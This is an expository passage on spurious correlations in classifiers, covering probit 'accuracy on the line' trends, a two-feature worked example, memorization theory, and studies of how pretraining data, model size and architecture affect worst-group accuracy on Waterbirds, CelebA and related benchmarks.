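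Miller and colleagues simulate an extreme version, in which an adversary picks one trained classifier and moves the class means directly against its weights. The adversary's $\Delta$ is only 3% as long as the random one. By the formula above, it lowers that classifier's shifted accuracy by 0.47 probit units, while a full-length random shift typically changes it by about 0.05. The Waterbirds shift similarly works against the learned weights, although nobody designed its backgrounds to defeat a particular network.

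Pretraining can also break the condition that the weights are independent of $\Delta$. If the extra data contain information about $\Delta$, the classifier can benefit and end up above the line.

Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra give another explanation of the line, which Teney, Oh and colleagues summarize in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They assume that each example is about as likely to occur in the shifted data as in the original data, and that a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. A test set of minority examples violates the first assumption, because those examples are rare in the training data.

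### A worked example with two features

The following example is an illustration and does not describe any particular benchmark. Suppose the input has a core feature with mean $y$ and a spurious feature with mean $a$, both with variance 1 and independent noise. The attribute $a$ equals $y$ in the majority and $-y$ in the minority. A classifier adds the features with weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ and predicts the sign of the sum. Its accuracies are

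$$M = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_c+w_s}{\sqrt{w_c^2+w_s^2}}\right), \qquad m = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_c-w_s}{\sqrt{w_c^2+w_s^2}}\right),$$

where $M$ is for the majority and $m$ for the minority. The table assumes that 95% of the data belong to the majority.

| $w_s/w_c$ | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.7% | 76.7% | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 67.3% | 89.8% |
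| 0.75 | 91.9% | 57.9% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 90.0% |

Some reliance on the spurious feature raises average accuracy from 84.1% to 89.8%. But increasing the ratio from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.2 points to the average and lowers minority accuracy by 17 points. Average accuracy is highest at a ratio of about 0.76, where minority accuracy is 58%, not far above chance. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression with many features, where relying on a spurious correlation can lower the test loss on data like the training data.

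Now let the quality of the core feature vary as well. If its mean is $ky$ instead of $y$, and $r$ stands for $w_s/w_c$, the two probit accuracies are $(k+r)/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ and $(k-r)/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. The gap between them is

$$\Phi^{-1}(M) - \Phi^{-1}(m) = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1+r^2}},$$

which does not depend on $k$. Classifiers with the same $r$ therefore fall on a straight probit line with slope 1, however good or bad their core features are. The next table keeps $r$ at 0.5.

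| Core signal $k$ | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.4% | 50.0% | 79.9% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 67.3% | 89.8% |
| 1.5 | 96.3% | 81.4% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 98.3% |

Better core features raise the values in every column. Minority accuracy is still almost a straight line on probit axes when plotted against average accuracy instead of majority accuracy, with a slope just above 1. If $k$ stays at 1 and $r$ goes from 0 to 1, the squared probits of majority and minority accuracy add to 2, so the points trace an arc of a circle that runs downward as majority accuracy rises.

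Models that differ in both ways can produce the moon shape. For example, four classifiers with $(k,r)$ equal to $(0.5, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(2, 0.5)$ have majority accuracies of 69%, 81%, 91% and 99%, and minority accuracies of 69%, 50%, 67% and 91%. The second classifier uses the cue but has the same core feature as the first, while the last two have better core features. Liang and colleagues did not measure how much each network relied on each feature, so this is only a possible explanation of their curve.

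Izmailov and colleagues found a tighter trend after retraining last layers on balanced groups. The example also fits this result, because such retraining should bring $r$ close to zero for every model.

A narrow choice of models can hide the downward stretch. In the first table, the classifiers with ratios from 0.5 to 1 have averages within half a point of each other, but their minority accuracies range from 67% to 50%. A plot of only these would look like a vertical line. Teney and colleagues found a similar effect on Camelyon17, the tumor dataset. For each pretrained network, shifted accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose over the epochs of retraining. When they pooled the networks and kept only one training length, the points formed a vertical line. They warn that studies will miss this kind of trade-off if they discard every model with less than the best in-distribution accuracy.

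### How much the cue has to change

A spurious cue can still help on shifted data if the shift is mild. In the two-feature example, a classifier with a ratio of 0.5 is more accurate than one that ignores the cue whenever less than 29% of the test examples belong to the minority. On Waterbirds, the minority's weight is below that threshold in the training-weighted average and above it in the raw test average.

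Teney and colleagues study linear regression where some input features cause the target and keep the same relation to it in every environment, while other, spurious features are noisy copies of the target whose noise level depends on the environment. They prove that adding one more spurious feature lowers the loss on the original distribution and raises it on the shifted one, provided that the noise level changes enough between the two.

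Suppose the target is a core feature plus noise of variance 1. A regression on the core feature alone has a mean squared error of 1. Add a spurious feature equal to the target plus noise with standard deviation 1, and the best regression puts half its weight on each feature, which cuts the error to 0.5. If the noise in the spurious feature then triples, the error of the same regression rises to 2.5. The break-even point is a noise level of about 1.7. (The weights have to stay as training left them. The formula in the paper's main text uses weights fitted to the shifted data, and with those an extra feature could never hurt.)

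According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a shift is a good test of causal features when it reverses the non-causal correlations or weakens them enough. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under such a shift should not have a strong positive correlation. They conclude that most popular benchmarks are poor tests of robustness to spurious correlations, because they do show a strong positive correlation.

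That would help explain why so many ordinary shifts produce a line. But models can fall on a line even when the cue is harmful. In the second table, the cue reverses completely and every classifier does much worse on the minority than on the majority, yet the points are perfectly linear because all the classifiers rely on the cue equally. Salaudeen and colleagues' inference works only if the models differ enough in how much they rely on the cue.

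Pooling dissimilar shifted examples can also make models fall on a line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that a strong positive correlation can be an artifact of this pooling. A test set that mixes majority and minority groups could hide a model's failure on one group in the same way, whereas worst-group accuracy measures each group separately.

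### The theory of Liang and colleagues

Liang and colleagues use a different argument in their theoretical appendix. Let $Y$ be the label (0 or 1), $X$ the input, and $Z$ the subpopulation, with $Z=1$ for the majority. They assume that $X$ is independent of $Z$ given $Y$. For Waterbirds, this means that photographs of waterbirds have the same distribution in the water and land subpopulations.

Write $T_1$ and $T_0$ for a classifier's accuracy on the two labels. Under the assumption, these are the same in both subpopulations, so accuracy in subpopulation $z$ is

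$$T_1\,P(Y=1\mid Z=z) + T_0\,P(Y=0\mid Z=z).$$

Subtracting the two subpopulations and applying Bayes' theorem gives the result:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{P(Y=1)\,P(Y=0)}{P(Z=1)\,P(Z=0)}\;|\pi_1-\pi_0|\;|T_1-T_0|,$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of the majority subpopulation within each label. The difference $|\pi_1-\pi_0|$ measures the strength of the spurious correlation. If both labels and both subpopulations are equally common, $\pi_1=0.9$ and $\pi_0=0.1$, a classifier that is 90% accurate on one label and 80% on the other has a gap of 8 points.

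The algebra is right, but the assumption rules out the failure the benchmarks were built to measure. It implies that a CelebA classifier is equally accurate on blond men and blond women, which was far from true of Liu and colleagues' classifier. In the two-feature example, the classifier is equally accurate on both labels, so the formula gives a gap of zero, but at a ratio of 0.5 accuracy differs by 24 points between the majority and minority groups.

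The formula also does not explain the controlled experiment on Modified-CIFAR4. The shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are computed on the test images, which the researchers kept fixed while they strengthened the correlation in training. Any change in the gap would have to come from $|T_1-T_0|$, and the theorem does not cover how training affects that term.

The paper explains the curve using the ROC curve, which plots $T_1$ against $1-T_0$ as a classifier's decision threshold moves and is usually not straight. If different networks behave like one classifier with different thresholds, their subpopulation accuracies will not lie on a straight line either. The paper says that this is a simplification and that real networks may not share an ROC curve.

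An ordinary ROC curve also bends in the opposite direction from the moon-shaped curve. Suppose the scores for the two labels are normal with means $\pm1$ and variance 1, and that 90% of one subpopulation and 10% of the other have label 1. Thresholds of $-1$, 0 and 1 give subpopulation accuracies of (93%, 55%), (84%, 84%) and (55%, 93%). Choosing between the two outer thresholds by coin flip gives 74% on both, so the middle classifier is well above the segment that joins the other two. On the moon-shaped curve the trained models lie below such segments, so the ROC argument gives a reason to expect some curve, but not the one in the experiments.

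### Why large models can memorize the minority

The two-feature classifier has too few weights to fit every training example, but modern networks often have more than enough. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) analyze what happens when a model can reach zero training error, and why it might still depend on the spurious feature.

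Their argument is about how many examples a model has to memorize to fit the training data. A model that uses the background gets the majority right but has to memorize the minority, while a model that uses the core feature has to memorize every example, in any group, on which that feature is misleading or unclear. If training favors solutions that memorize less, the model will use whichever feature leaves fewer examples to memorize.

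One simulation has 3,000 training examples, 300 of them from the minority. The core features alone would be right only about 84% of the time, which leaves roughly 480 examples to memorize. The spurious features identify the attribute almost perfectly, so a model that relies on them has to memorize only the minority examples, roughly 300. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models had a worst-group error of around 55%, even though their average error was lower. When the spurious features were replaced with pure noise, or the groups were made equally large, larger models did better on the worst group too.

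For the proof, Sagawa and colleagues use one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features:

1. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. A model can put weight along one example's noise vector and correct that prediction while barely affecting any other. This is their definition of memorizing.
2. Unregularized logistic regression on separable data converges to the classifier with the largest margin. That is the same as the smallest weight vector $w$ that satisfies $y_i\,w^\top x_i \ge 1$ for every training example.
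3. Each memorized example adds to the length of $w$. For positive constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, some classifier that ignores the core feature has $\|w\|^2 \le c_1 + c_2\,n_{\min}/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, while every classifier that ignores the spurious feature has $\|w\|^2 \ge c_3\,n/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$.
4. When the minority count $n_{\min}$ is much smaller than the total $n$, the spurious solution is shorter, so training prefers it.

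The full theorem also covers classifiers that mix the two features. It gives a worst-group error of at least 2/3 for a large enough $N$, compared with less than 1/4 for a reweighted model without noise features. But it applies only when the spurious feature is nearly noiseless and there are at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, whereas the ratio in Waterbirds is 19 to 1. The theorem proves that the effect can occur, but the simulation is better evidence that it occurs at realistic ratios.

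The small models in this comparison were trained with extra weight on the minority groups. Such weights make no difference for large models, because the largest-margin classifier is the same with or without them. Removing majority examples does, because it reduces the number of examples that a core-feature solution would have to memorize. Under ERM, even small models had poor worst-group accuracy, as the two-feature example suggests. They use the cue because it improves average accuracy, whether or not they can memorize anything.

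The argument assumes that the core features do not improve as the model grows. In Waterbirds, a model that relies on the spurious feature must memorize 240 minority images, so relying on the core feature requires less memorization once it fails on fewer than 240 images. A larger network with better pretrained features might pass that point, so the theory does not imply that size is harmful in general, and experiments have found both harm and benefit from larger models.

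Models may rely on a spurious feature even when the core features are not noisy. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on easy-to-learn tasks, where one would expect them to succeed. The classifiers still use the spurious feature, which the paper attributes to a geometric and a statistical skew that the correlation introduces into the data.

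### Memorizing wrong labels

Memorizing mislabeled examples can also turn a rising line into a falling one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) consider a linear classifier whose inputs include signal features, which determine the label, and many nuisance features, which do not. The shift changes only the nuisance features. They prove that error on the shifted distribution is high if the classifier gives weight to many nuisance features, those weights point against the average shift, and its margins are small. Fitting mislabeled examples spreads weight over more nuisance features. A larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize, so adding training data can raise error on the shifted distribution while lowering it on the original one.

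They tested this with more than 400 fine-tuned networks on satellite images with an added correlation between region and label. Among networks that fitted all the training labels, the two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean, so the spurious correlation alone did not reverse the trend. They moved in opposite directions when the researchers corrupted each label with probability 0.5. When networks did not fit all the noisy labels, for example because of early stopping, the correlation was positive but weaker. That rate of corruption is far above any plausible error rate in the four benchmarks, so the experiment is better evidence of a mechanism than an explanation of the benchmark results. It suggests that label errors could matter more for networks trained to fit every example.

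### What linear models leave out

A linear classifier gives the spurious feature the same weight however extreme its value, so a strong enough background can outweigh any bird. The best possible classifier in the two-feature example is nonlinear because it limits the background's influence. Since the attribute matches the label 95% of the time, the background should never count for more than odds of 19 to 1, and a core feature above about 1.5 in the other direction should outweigh any background. A neural network can learn this limit, so it may be able to use the background to improve accuracy on the majority while losing less on the minority than the table suggests.

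The examples also treat the features as given, but a network learns its features during training. Learning the background early may affect how well it later learns the bird, so $k$ and $r$ are unlikely to vary independently. Sagawa and colleagues point out that real groups can differ in more than the attribute, such as in label noise, and that recognizing the label may take a more complicated function than recognizing the attribute. In their simulation, the label and the attribute are equally easy to learn apart from noise.

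The two-feature example has balanced labels and a classifier threshold fixed at zero. On CelebA and CivilComments, where one label is rare, models that differ only in threshold could spread out on a plot of worst-group against average accuracy for reasons mostly unrelated to the spurious attribute.

None of these theories can yet predict whether models will fall on a line for a new dataset. Miller and colleagues say this about their own Gaussian model and earlier explanations. To apply the two-feature formulas to Waterbirds, a researcher would have to know how much each network relies on the background, and measuring that already requires images in which the background doesn't match the bird.

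## Comparisons of pretraining data, model size and architecture

The linear examples in the previous section don't show whether model size helps the worst group, because a larger network may recognize birds better but can also memorize more exceptions. Several studies have varied pretraining data, model size or architecture while keeping the other factors as fixed as possible, and they find that pretraining data has the largest effect. Larger pretrained models do better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but on other benchmarks size sometimes makes no difference, or lowers worst-group accuracy (WGA) while average accuracy rises. The evidence that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks is weak.

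### Larger models trained with reweighting

In a 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues trained models of increasing size on CelebA and Waterbirds. They used reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so every group has the same total weight.

One study trained ResNet-10s, small convolutional networks, on CelebA at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had higher average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was below 40%.

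In one experiment on Waterbirds, a linear classifier was trained on random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. The number of combinations, from 1 to 10,000, set the size of the model. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4% with 90 combinations. Classifiers that fitted every training image reached at most 57.6%.

Average accuracy and WGA therefore moved in opposite directions as the models grew, which shows that a gain in average accuracy can come with a large drop in WGA. This doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues' conjecture, which covers only ERM.

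Model size alone did not cause the loss in worst-group accuracy. Larger models had higher worst-group and average accuracy when every group was cut down to the size of the smallest, which left only 3.4% of the CelebA training data and 4.6% of the Waterbirds data. A large network trained on the reduced CelebA data still had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9% and an average accuracy of 88.9%, compared with 74.4% and 88.7% for the small reweighted network trained on all the data.

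### Larger models trained with ERM

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ERM training without group labels. They varied the depth and width of ResNets, VGG networks and MobileNets for images, and of BERT for text. They trained each model from both pretrained and random weights until it fitted nearly all the training data.

| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
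|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | WGA rises with size | Little change | WGA rises with size |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

In one study, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% lower worst-group error on Waterbirds than a pretrained ResNet-18. The study recommends that developers without group labels use larger pretrained models.

The two studies' findings on model size differ mostly for small models. Pham and colleagues also trained the 2020 study's two kinds of model with ERM instead of reweighting. Worst-group error fell slightly as the models grew and levelled off near 50%. Large models therefore did poorly with either objective, while small models did well only with reweighting, which forced them to find a rule that also worked for the minority groups. A model large enough to memorize the whole training set can satisfy the reweighted objective without such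 a rule, so larger models lose the benefit that small models get from reweighting.

Model size also increased in different ways in the two Waterbirds experiments. One added random combinations of a fixed network's features, which gives a classifier more capacity to memorize but no new information about the bird. The other replaced a pretrained ResNet-18 with a pretrained ResNet-152, which adds both capacity and features that the deeper network learned from over a million other photographs. In the two-feature example, only the second change can raise the core signal $k$. This would also explain why size did not help networks that started from random weights.

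Pham and colleagues used the same training settings for every model size within a series. This makes the comparison simple, but the settings may suit some sizes better than others.

### Size and class balance

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that the effect of model size also depends on class balance. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a convolutional network, on the image benchmarks and five sizes of BERT on the text benchmarks. The models had 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. For each size, they compared ordinary ERM with training on balanced classes, which requires no group labels. They balanced the classes by discarding examples from the larger class, sampling the smaller class more often, or giving the smaller class more weight in the loss.

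With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy (WGA). The gain reached 12 points among models that fitted every training example and 40 points among models that did not. The 40-point gain may partly reflect the smallest models being too weak for the task. With unbalanced classes or an unsuitable balancing method, WGA stayed flat or fell as models grew, with the largest declines on CivilComments.

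The 2021 study didn't include CivilComments, so its advice to use a larger model doesn't necessarily apply there. CivilComments has the most uneven classes of the four benchmarks. MultiNLI's classes are balanced, which fits the finding that larger pretrained BERT models did better on it under plain ERM.

LaBonte and colleagues also repeated the earlier ResNet comparison with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, balancing made the benefit of model size much larger. On CelebA, it raised WGA at every size, but WGA still did not improve with size, whereas it did for the ConvNeXt-V2 models. The effect of model size may therefore differ between network families even on the same benchmark.

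### Supervised, self-supervised and random starts

Izmailov and colleagues compared five starting points for a ResNet-50. One was random weights, one came from pretraining on ImageNet with its 1,000 labels, and three came from pretraining on the same photographs without labels, using the self-supervised methods DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Such methods typically train a network to produce similar features for differently altered copies of one image. The researchers fine-tuned each network with ERM, then measured the quality of its features by its WGA after last-layer retraining.

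Supervised pretraining gave the best results overall, with the self-supervised methods close behind. The randomly initialized network did much worse on Waterbirds and on the satellite images, but only somewhat worse on CelebA. One likely reason is that Waterbirds has far fewer training images than CelebA, probably too few for a network to learn to recognize birds from scratch. Yang and colleagues also found that supervised pretraining usually gave higher worst-group accuracy than self-supervised pretraining.

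### A network that never trained on Waterbirds

Izmailov and colleagues then took a ResNet-50 pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet and, without fine-tuning it, trained only a new last layer on balanced Waterbirds validation images. Although the network's features came entirely from ImageNet, its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. Fine-tuning the whole network on the Waterbirds training set before retraining the last layer raised this to 92.9%.

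The effect was stronger for ConvNeXt Large, a bigger convolutional network pretrained on the version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. Its worst-group accuracy was 94.0% without fine-tuning on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it, so the fine-tuning had contributed almost nothing to its features.

The larger ImageNet has many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so a network pretrained on it has already learned from labeled examples to tell those birds apart. Even the smaller ImageNet has classes for albatrosses and pelicans. Researchers designed Waterbirds to test whether a model can learn to recognize birds from data in which the background is misleading. If the model could already recognize them, a high WGA may reflect the pretraining labels more than how the model copes with a misleading cue. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of feature learning,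 especially for models with large-scale pretraining.

Overlap between ImageNet and Waterbirds could also make the relation between average and worst-group accuracy look more general than it is. Prior knowledge of bird species raises accuracy on every group, so networks with more of it will score higher on both measures. A developer whose task has no counterpart in ImageNet can't assume the same trend will hold. Species-level features might also make the mislabeled species in Waterbirds easier to learn, since the last layer would only need to treat a few species as exceptions.

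Waterbirds is still hard for ERM despite the overlap. When Izmailov and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same pretraining using ERM, its WGA was only 68.9%. The model had useful bird features from the start, but after ERM training it still gave the background too much weight.

Results on CelebA depend less on pretraining alone. The best result was 88.3% without fine-tuning, from ConvNeXt XLarge, and 92.2% with it. Fine-tuning improved the features of every network tested on CelebA, the satellite images and the X-rays, so results on those datasets better reflect what models learn from the benchmark itself.

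### More pretraining data

Yang and colleagues compared three pretraining datasets: the 1,000-class ImageNet (1.2 million images), the larger ImageNet (14 million images) and SWAG (3.6 billion Instagram photographs, with their hashtags as rough labels). Worst-group accuracy rose with almost every increase in dataset size on Waterbirds and on NICO++, which contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in varying contexts. The pretraining dataset had by far the largest effect of all the factors they examined in these image experiments, including architecture and pretraining method.

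The larger pretraining datasets are also more varied and probably contain more birds. The researchers name Waterbirds and NICO++ as the clearest cases, but not CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset. Pretraining photographs may help most when they resemble the images in the task. The researchers also had to rely on publicly available networks, which do not cover every combination of architecture, method and dataset.

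*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) compares pretraining on the smaller ImageNet with pretraining on the larger one. Ghosal, Ming and Li fine-tuned twelve networks on Waterbirds with ERM. The first three rows of the table are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between all of them. The last three are convolutional ResNets, which first combine information from neighboring pixels.

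| Network | Parameters | Average, 1,000 classes | WGA, 1,000 classes | Average, 22,000 classes | WGA, 22,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 85.9% | 44.6% | 96.8% | 89.3% |
| ViT-Small | 22 million | 84.5% | 46.7% | 96.3% | 85.5% |
| ViT-Tiny | 6 million | 83.4% | 41.8% | 89.5% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50, triple width | 211 million | 87.0% | 60.3% | 94.9% | 80.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 43 million | 87.3% | 64.9% | 94.1% | 77.5% |
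| ResNet-50 | 24 million | 86.3% | 63.5% | 92.1% | 75.1% |

More pretraining data raised worst-group accuracy for all six networks, by 12 to 20 points for the ResNets and 30 to 45 points for the transformers. The transformer comparison is not perfectly controlled because the versions pretrained on the smaller ImageNet also used different image augmentations.

Pretraining data also changed the effect of model size. With the larger ImageNet dataset, worst-group accuracy rose with each increase in size in both families, but with the smaller one, the largest network in each family did worse on this measure than the middle one. This is consistent with the idea that extra capacity helps the worst group mainly when pretraining gives the network better features.

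Across the twelve networks, average accuracy and WGA have a correlation of about 0.95. Many of the averages are too low to be training-weighted, so they are almost certainly raw test averages, which inflate the correlation. But ViT-Base and ResNet-50, when pretrained on the smaller ImageNet, have averages within half a point of each other and WGAs of 44.6% and 63.5%, respectively.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

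Ghosal and colleagues conclude that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks when pretrained on enough data. Their main evidence is that ViT-Base reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds, almost nine points above a ResNet with more than twice as many parameters. The advantage was smaller on a CelebA task, 94.1% against 89.8%. These figures are not comparable with the usual CelebA results because the task was to detect gray hair instead of blond hair.

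Izmailov and colleagues replied with a stronger convolutional network. Their ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on the larger ImageNet and fine-tuned on the smaller one, reached 88.9% on Waterbirds with plain ERM. The 0.4-point difference from ViT-Base is smaller than the sampling error for the worst group, and ViT-Base's score varied by about two points between training runs. So a convolutional network can do as well as a transformer. The ResNets in the earlier comparison use an older design, which may explain much of their disadvantage.

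ConvNeXt Large has more than twice as many parameters as ViT-Base, so the reply doesn't prove that the two kinds of network are equally robust at the same size. But Yang and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for either network when they compared a ResNet-50 with a ViT-Base. The ResNet did better on Waterbirds and the chest X-rays, and the transformer did better on NICO++.

Another test by Ghosal and colleagues suggests that background reliance explains only part of the transformer's lead. They pasted each bird onto both a land and a water background and measured how often a network that got one version right also got the other right. ViT-Base did so 93.9% of the time and the triple-width ResNet 92.9%, a much smaller gap than in worst-group accuracy. The test used all 11,788 birds, including those in the training set, so it may understate how much the networks differ on new birds.

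### Vision-language models without fine-tuning

The networks discussed so far all learned from a benchmark's skewed training data, or at least had a new last layer trained on its images. Many current image classifiers are not trained on the benchmark. A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions, and a user can then classify a photograph by finding the text description that matches it best, which is called *zero-shot* classification.

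Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models of this kind. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, come from 16 families and were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. The researchers measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and WGA on CelebA and UrbanCars. The UrbanCars task is to tell city cars from country cars. Its eight groups combine the type of car with two spurious attributes, the background and an added object such as a traffic light or a cow.

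The first three rows of the table show Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the models. The last row comes from comparisons of models that differ only in the size of the image network.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with training set size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
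| Average change with a larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

ImageNet accuracy predicts WGA moderately well on CelebA and poorly on UrbanCars. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.0% and 83.1% had UrbanCars WGAs of 31.2% and 86.4%. This does not directly test "accuracy on the line", because ImageNet accuracy measures performance on a different task rather than in-distribution accuracy on cars or hair color. But developers often choose vision-language models by ImageNet accuracy, and on UrbanCars they could easily pick a model with low WGA that way.

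Larger models had less of an advantage in the controlled comparisons than in the overall correlations. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, but on CelebA in only 10 and on UrbanCars in 12. Much of the overall correlation between size and CelebA WGA may therefore come from other advantages of large models, such as better training data. The average loss of 0.6 points on CelebA is about one photograph in a group of 180 blond men, so it is best treated as no effect.

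The loss on UrbanCars is larger but uneven. The 26 comparisons use every pair of sizes within 11 sets of otherwise matching models, so they are not independent. From the smallest to the largest model in each set, WGA rose in four sets, stayed the same in one and fell in six. Five of the six falls were in SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which are related families, so larger size may reduce robustness in those families rather than in models generally.

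The researchers also divided the UrbanCars images by how many cues were misleading. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the object both matched the car, and 0.16 when neither did. The correlation between training set size and accuracy was 0.53 when both matched and 0.54 when neither did. So larger models were mainly better at images where the context helped, while more training data went with higher accuracy whether or not the context was misleading.

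Zero-shot results also depend on the wording of the text descriptions, which can make a model favor one class. When Sarridis and colleagues tried a different set of 80 templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars WGA rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation between training set size and WGA rose from 0.41 to 0.49. Training set size still had the stronger correlation, but the change weakens the claim that model size is irrelevant.

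### Filtered and unfiltered training data

Sarridis and colleagues argue that data quality matters as well as quantity. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, a dataset of similar size that the researchers describe as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. They attribute the gap of about 25 points to filtering alone.

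That attribution is too strong, because the two groups contain different models. Most of the DFNDR-2B models seem to belong to one family, MobileCLIP2, which has its own architecture and training method. Other pairs in the same results show a much less regular effect:

| Dataset | Filtering | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp-1B | Filtered | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-1B | Unfiltered | 52.7% | 62.0% |
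| MetaCLIP-400M | Curated | 74.7% | 47.5% |
| LAION-400M | Loosely filtered | 79.0% | 60.3% |

These pairs also mix different models, so they can't rule out an effect of filtering, but they do show that a filtered dataset doesn't guarantee a high WGA. The evidence that quantity matters is somewhat stronger, because the correlation with training set size holds on both benchmarks and with both sets of text descriptions.

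One of the best models, a SigLIP model, had a WGA of 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars, with an ImageNet accuracy of 83.1%. Its CelebA WGA is 42 points above that of Liu and colleagues' ERM classifier. The SigLIP model was not trained on CelebA, where blond people are rare, so it may predict "blond" more readily than an ERM model. The study does not report average accuracy on CelebA, so it is unclear whether the high WGA came with lower accuracy on the other groups.

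### Models that answer questions about images

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a test for larger vision-language models, which can also answer free-form questions about a picture. They started with multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had answered incorrectly, and kept 124 cases in which a misleading cue seemed to cause the error, such as ski poles that make a walking person look like a skier. For each case, they generated ten synthetic images with the same cue. They then tested 15 models, including two pairs that differ mainly in size.

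| Model | Ordinary questions | Original misleading images | Synthetic misleading images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 73.1% | 37.9% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 78.2% | 31.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 79.8% | 33.9% | 42.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 77.6% | 37.9% | 42.4% |

Random guessing would score 40.7%. The larger Llama model was better on ordinary questions and worse on both kinds of misleading image, while the larger Qwen model showed no clear change. With only 124 original images, the standard error is about four points, so neither pair is strong evidence that increasing size lowers accuracy, though both lack the gain a developer might expect from a much larger model.

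Across all 15 models, accuracy on ordinary questions correlates at about 0.8 with accuracy on the synthetic images and 0.2 with accuracy on the original ones. The original images are a biased sample because the researchers chose them from GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on them and 47.0% on the synthetic images, where it had one of the best results. The higher correlation is therefore probably closer to the truth. It suggests that models with better general accuracy tend to handle misleading cues better, although a larger version of the same model may not.

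## Measurements of worst-group accuracy through training

Networks trained with ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA reach high average accuracy while they still misclassify most examples in their worst group. Worst-group accuracy then rises, sometimes with almost no change in the average. With group DRO and some kinds of reweighting, worst-group accuracy instead falls late in training while the average holds steady or improves. When training stops can therefore affect worst-group accuracy as much as the training method does.

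### Two stages of the same training

Sagawa and colleagues tested ERM and group DRO with the same settings, both after a small, fixed number of epochs and at convergence. The table gives the test accuracies.

| Benchmark | Method | Average, early | WGA, early | Average, converged | WGA, converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 93.8% | 6.7% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | ERM | 94.6% | 25.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
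| MultiNLI | ERM | 82.8% | 66.0% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 93.2% | 86.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 91.8% | 88.3% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |

With ERM, longer training raised worst-group accuracy by 53 points on Waterbirds and 16 points on CelebA, but average accuracy rose by only 3.5 and 0.2 points. Neither changed much on MultiNLI. With group DRO, longer training raised average accuracy and lowered worst-group accuracy on all three benchmarks.

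No single line fits these results, unlike on CIFAR-10, where training longer moved a model along the same line that other models followed. On probit axes, the slope from early to converged ERM is about 4.5 on Waterbirds and several times steeper on CelebA, while all three slopes for group DRO are negative. The models were measured at only two stages, so it is unclear what happened in between, such as whether WGA peaked.

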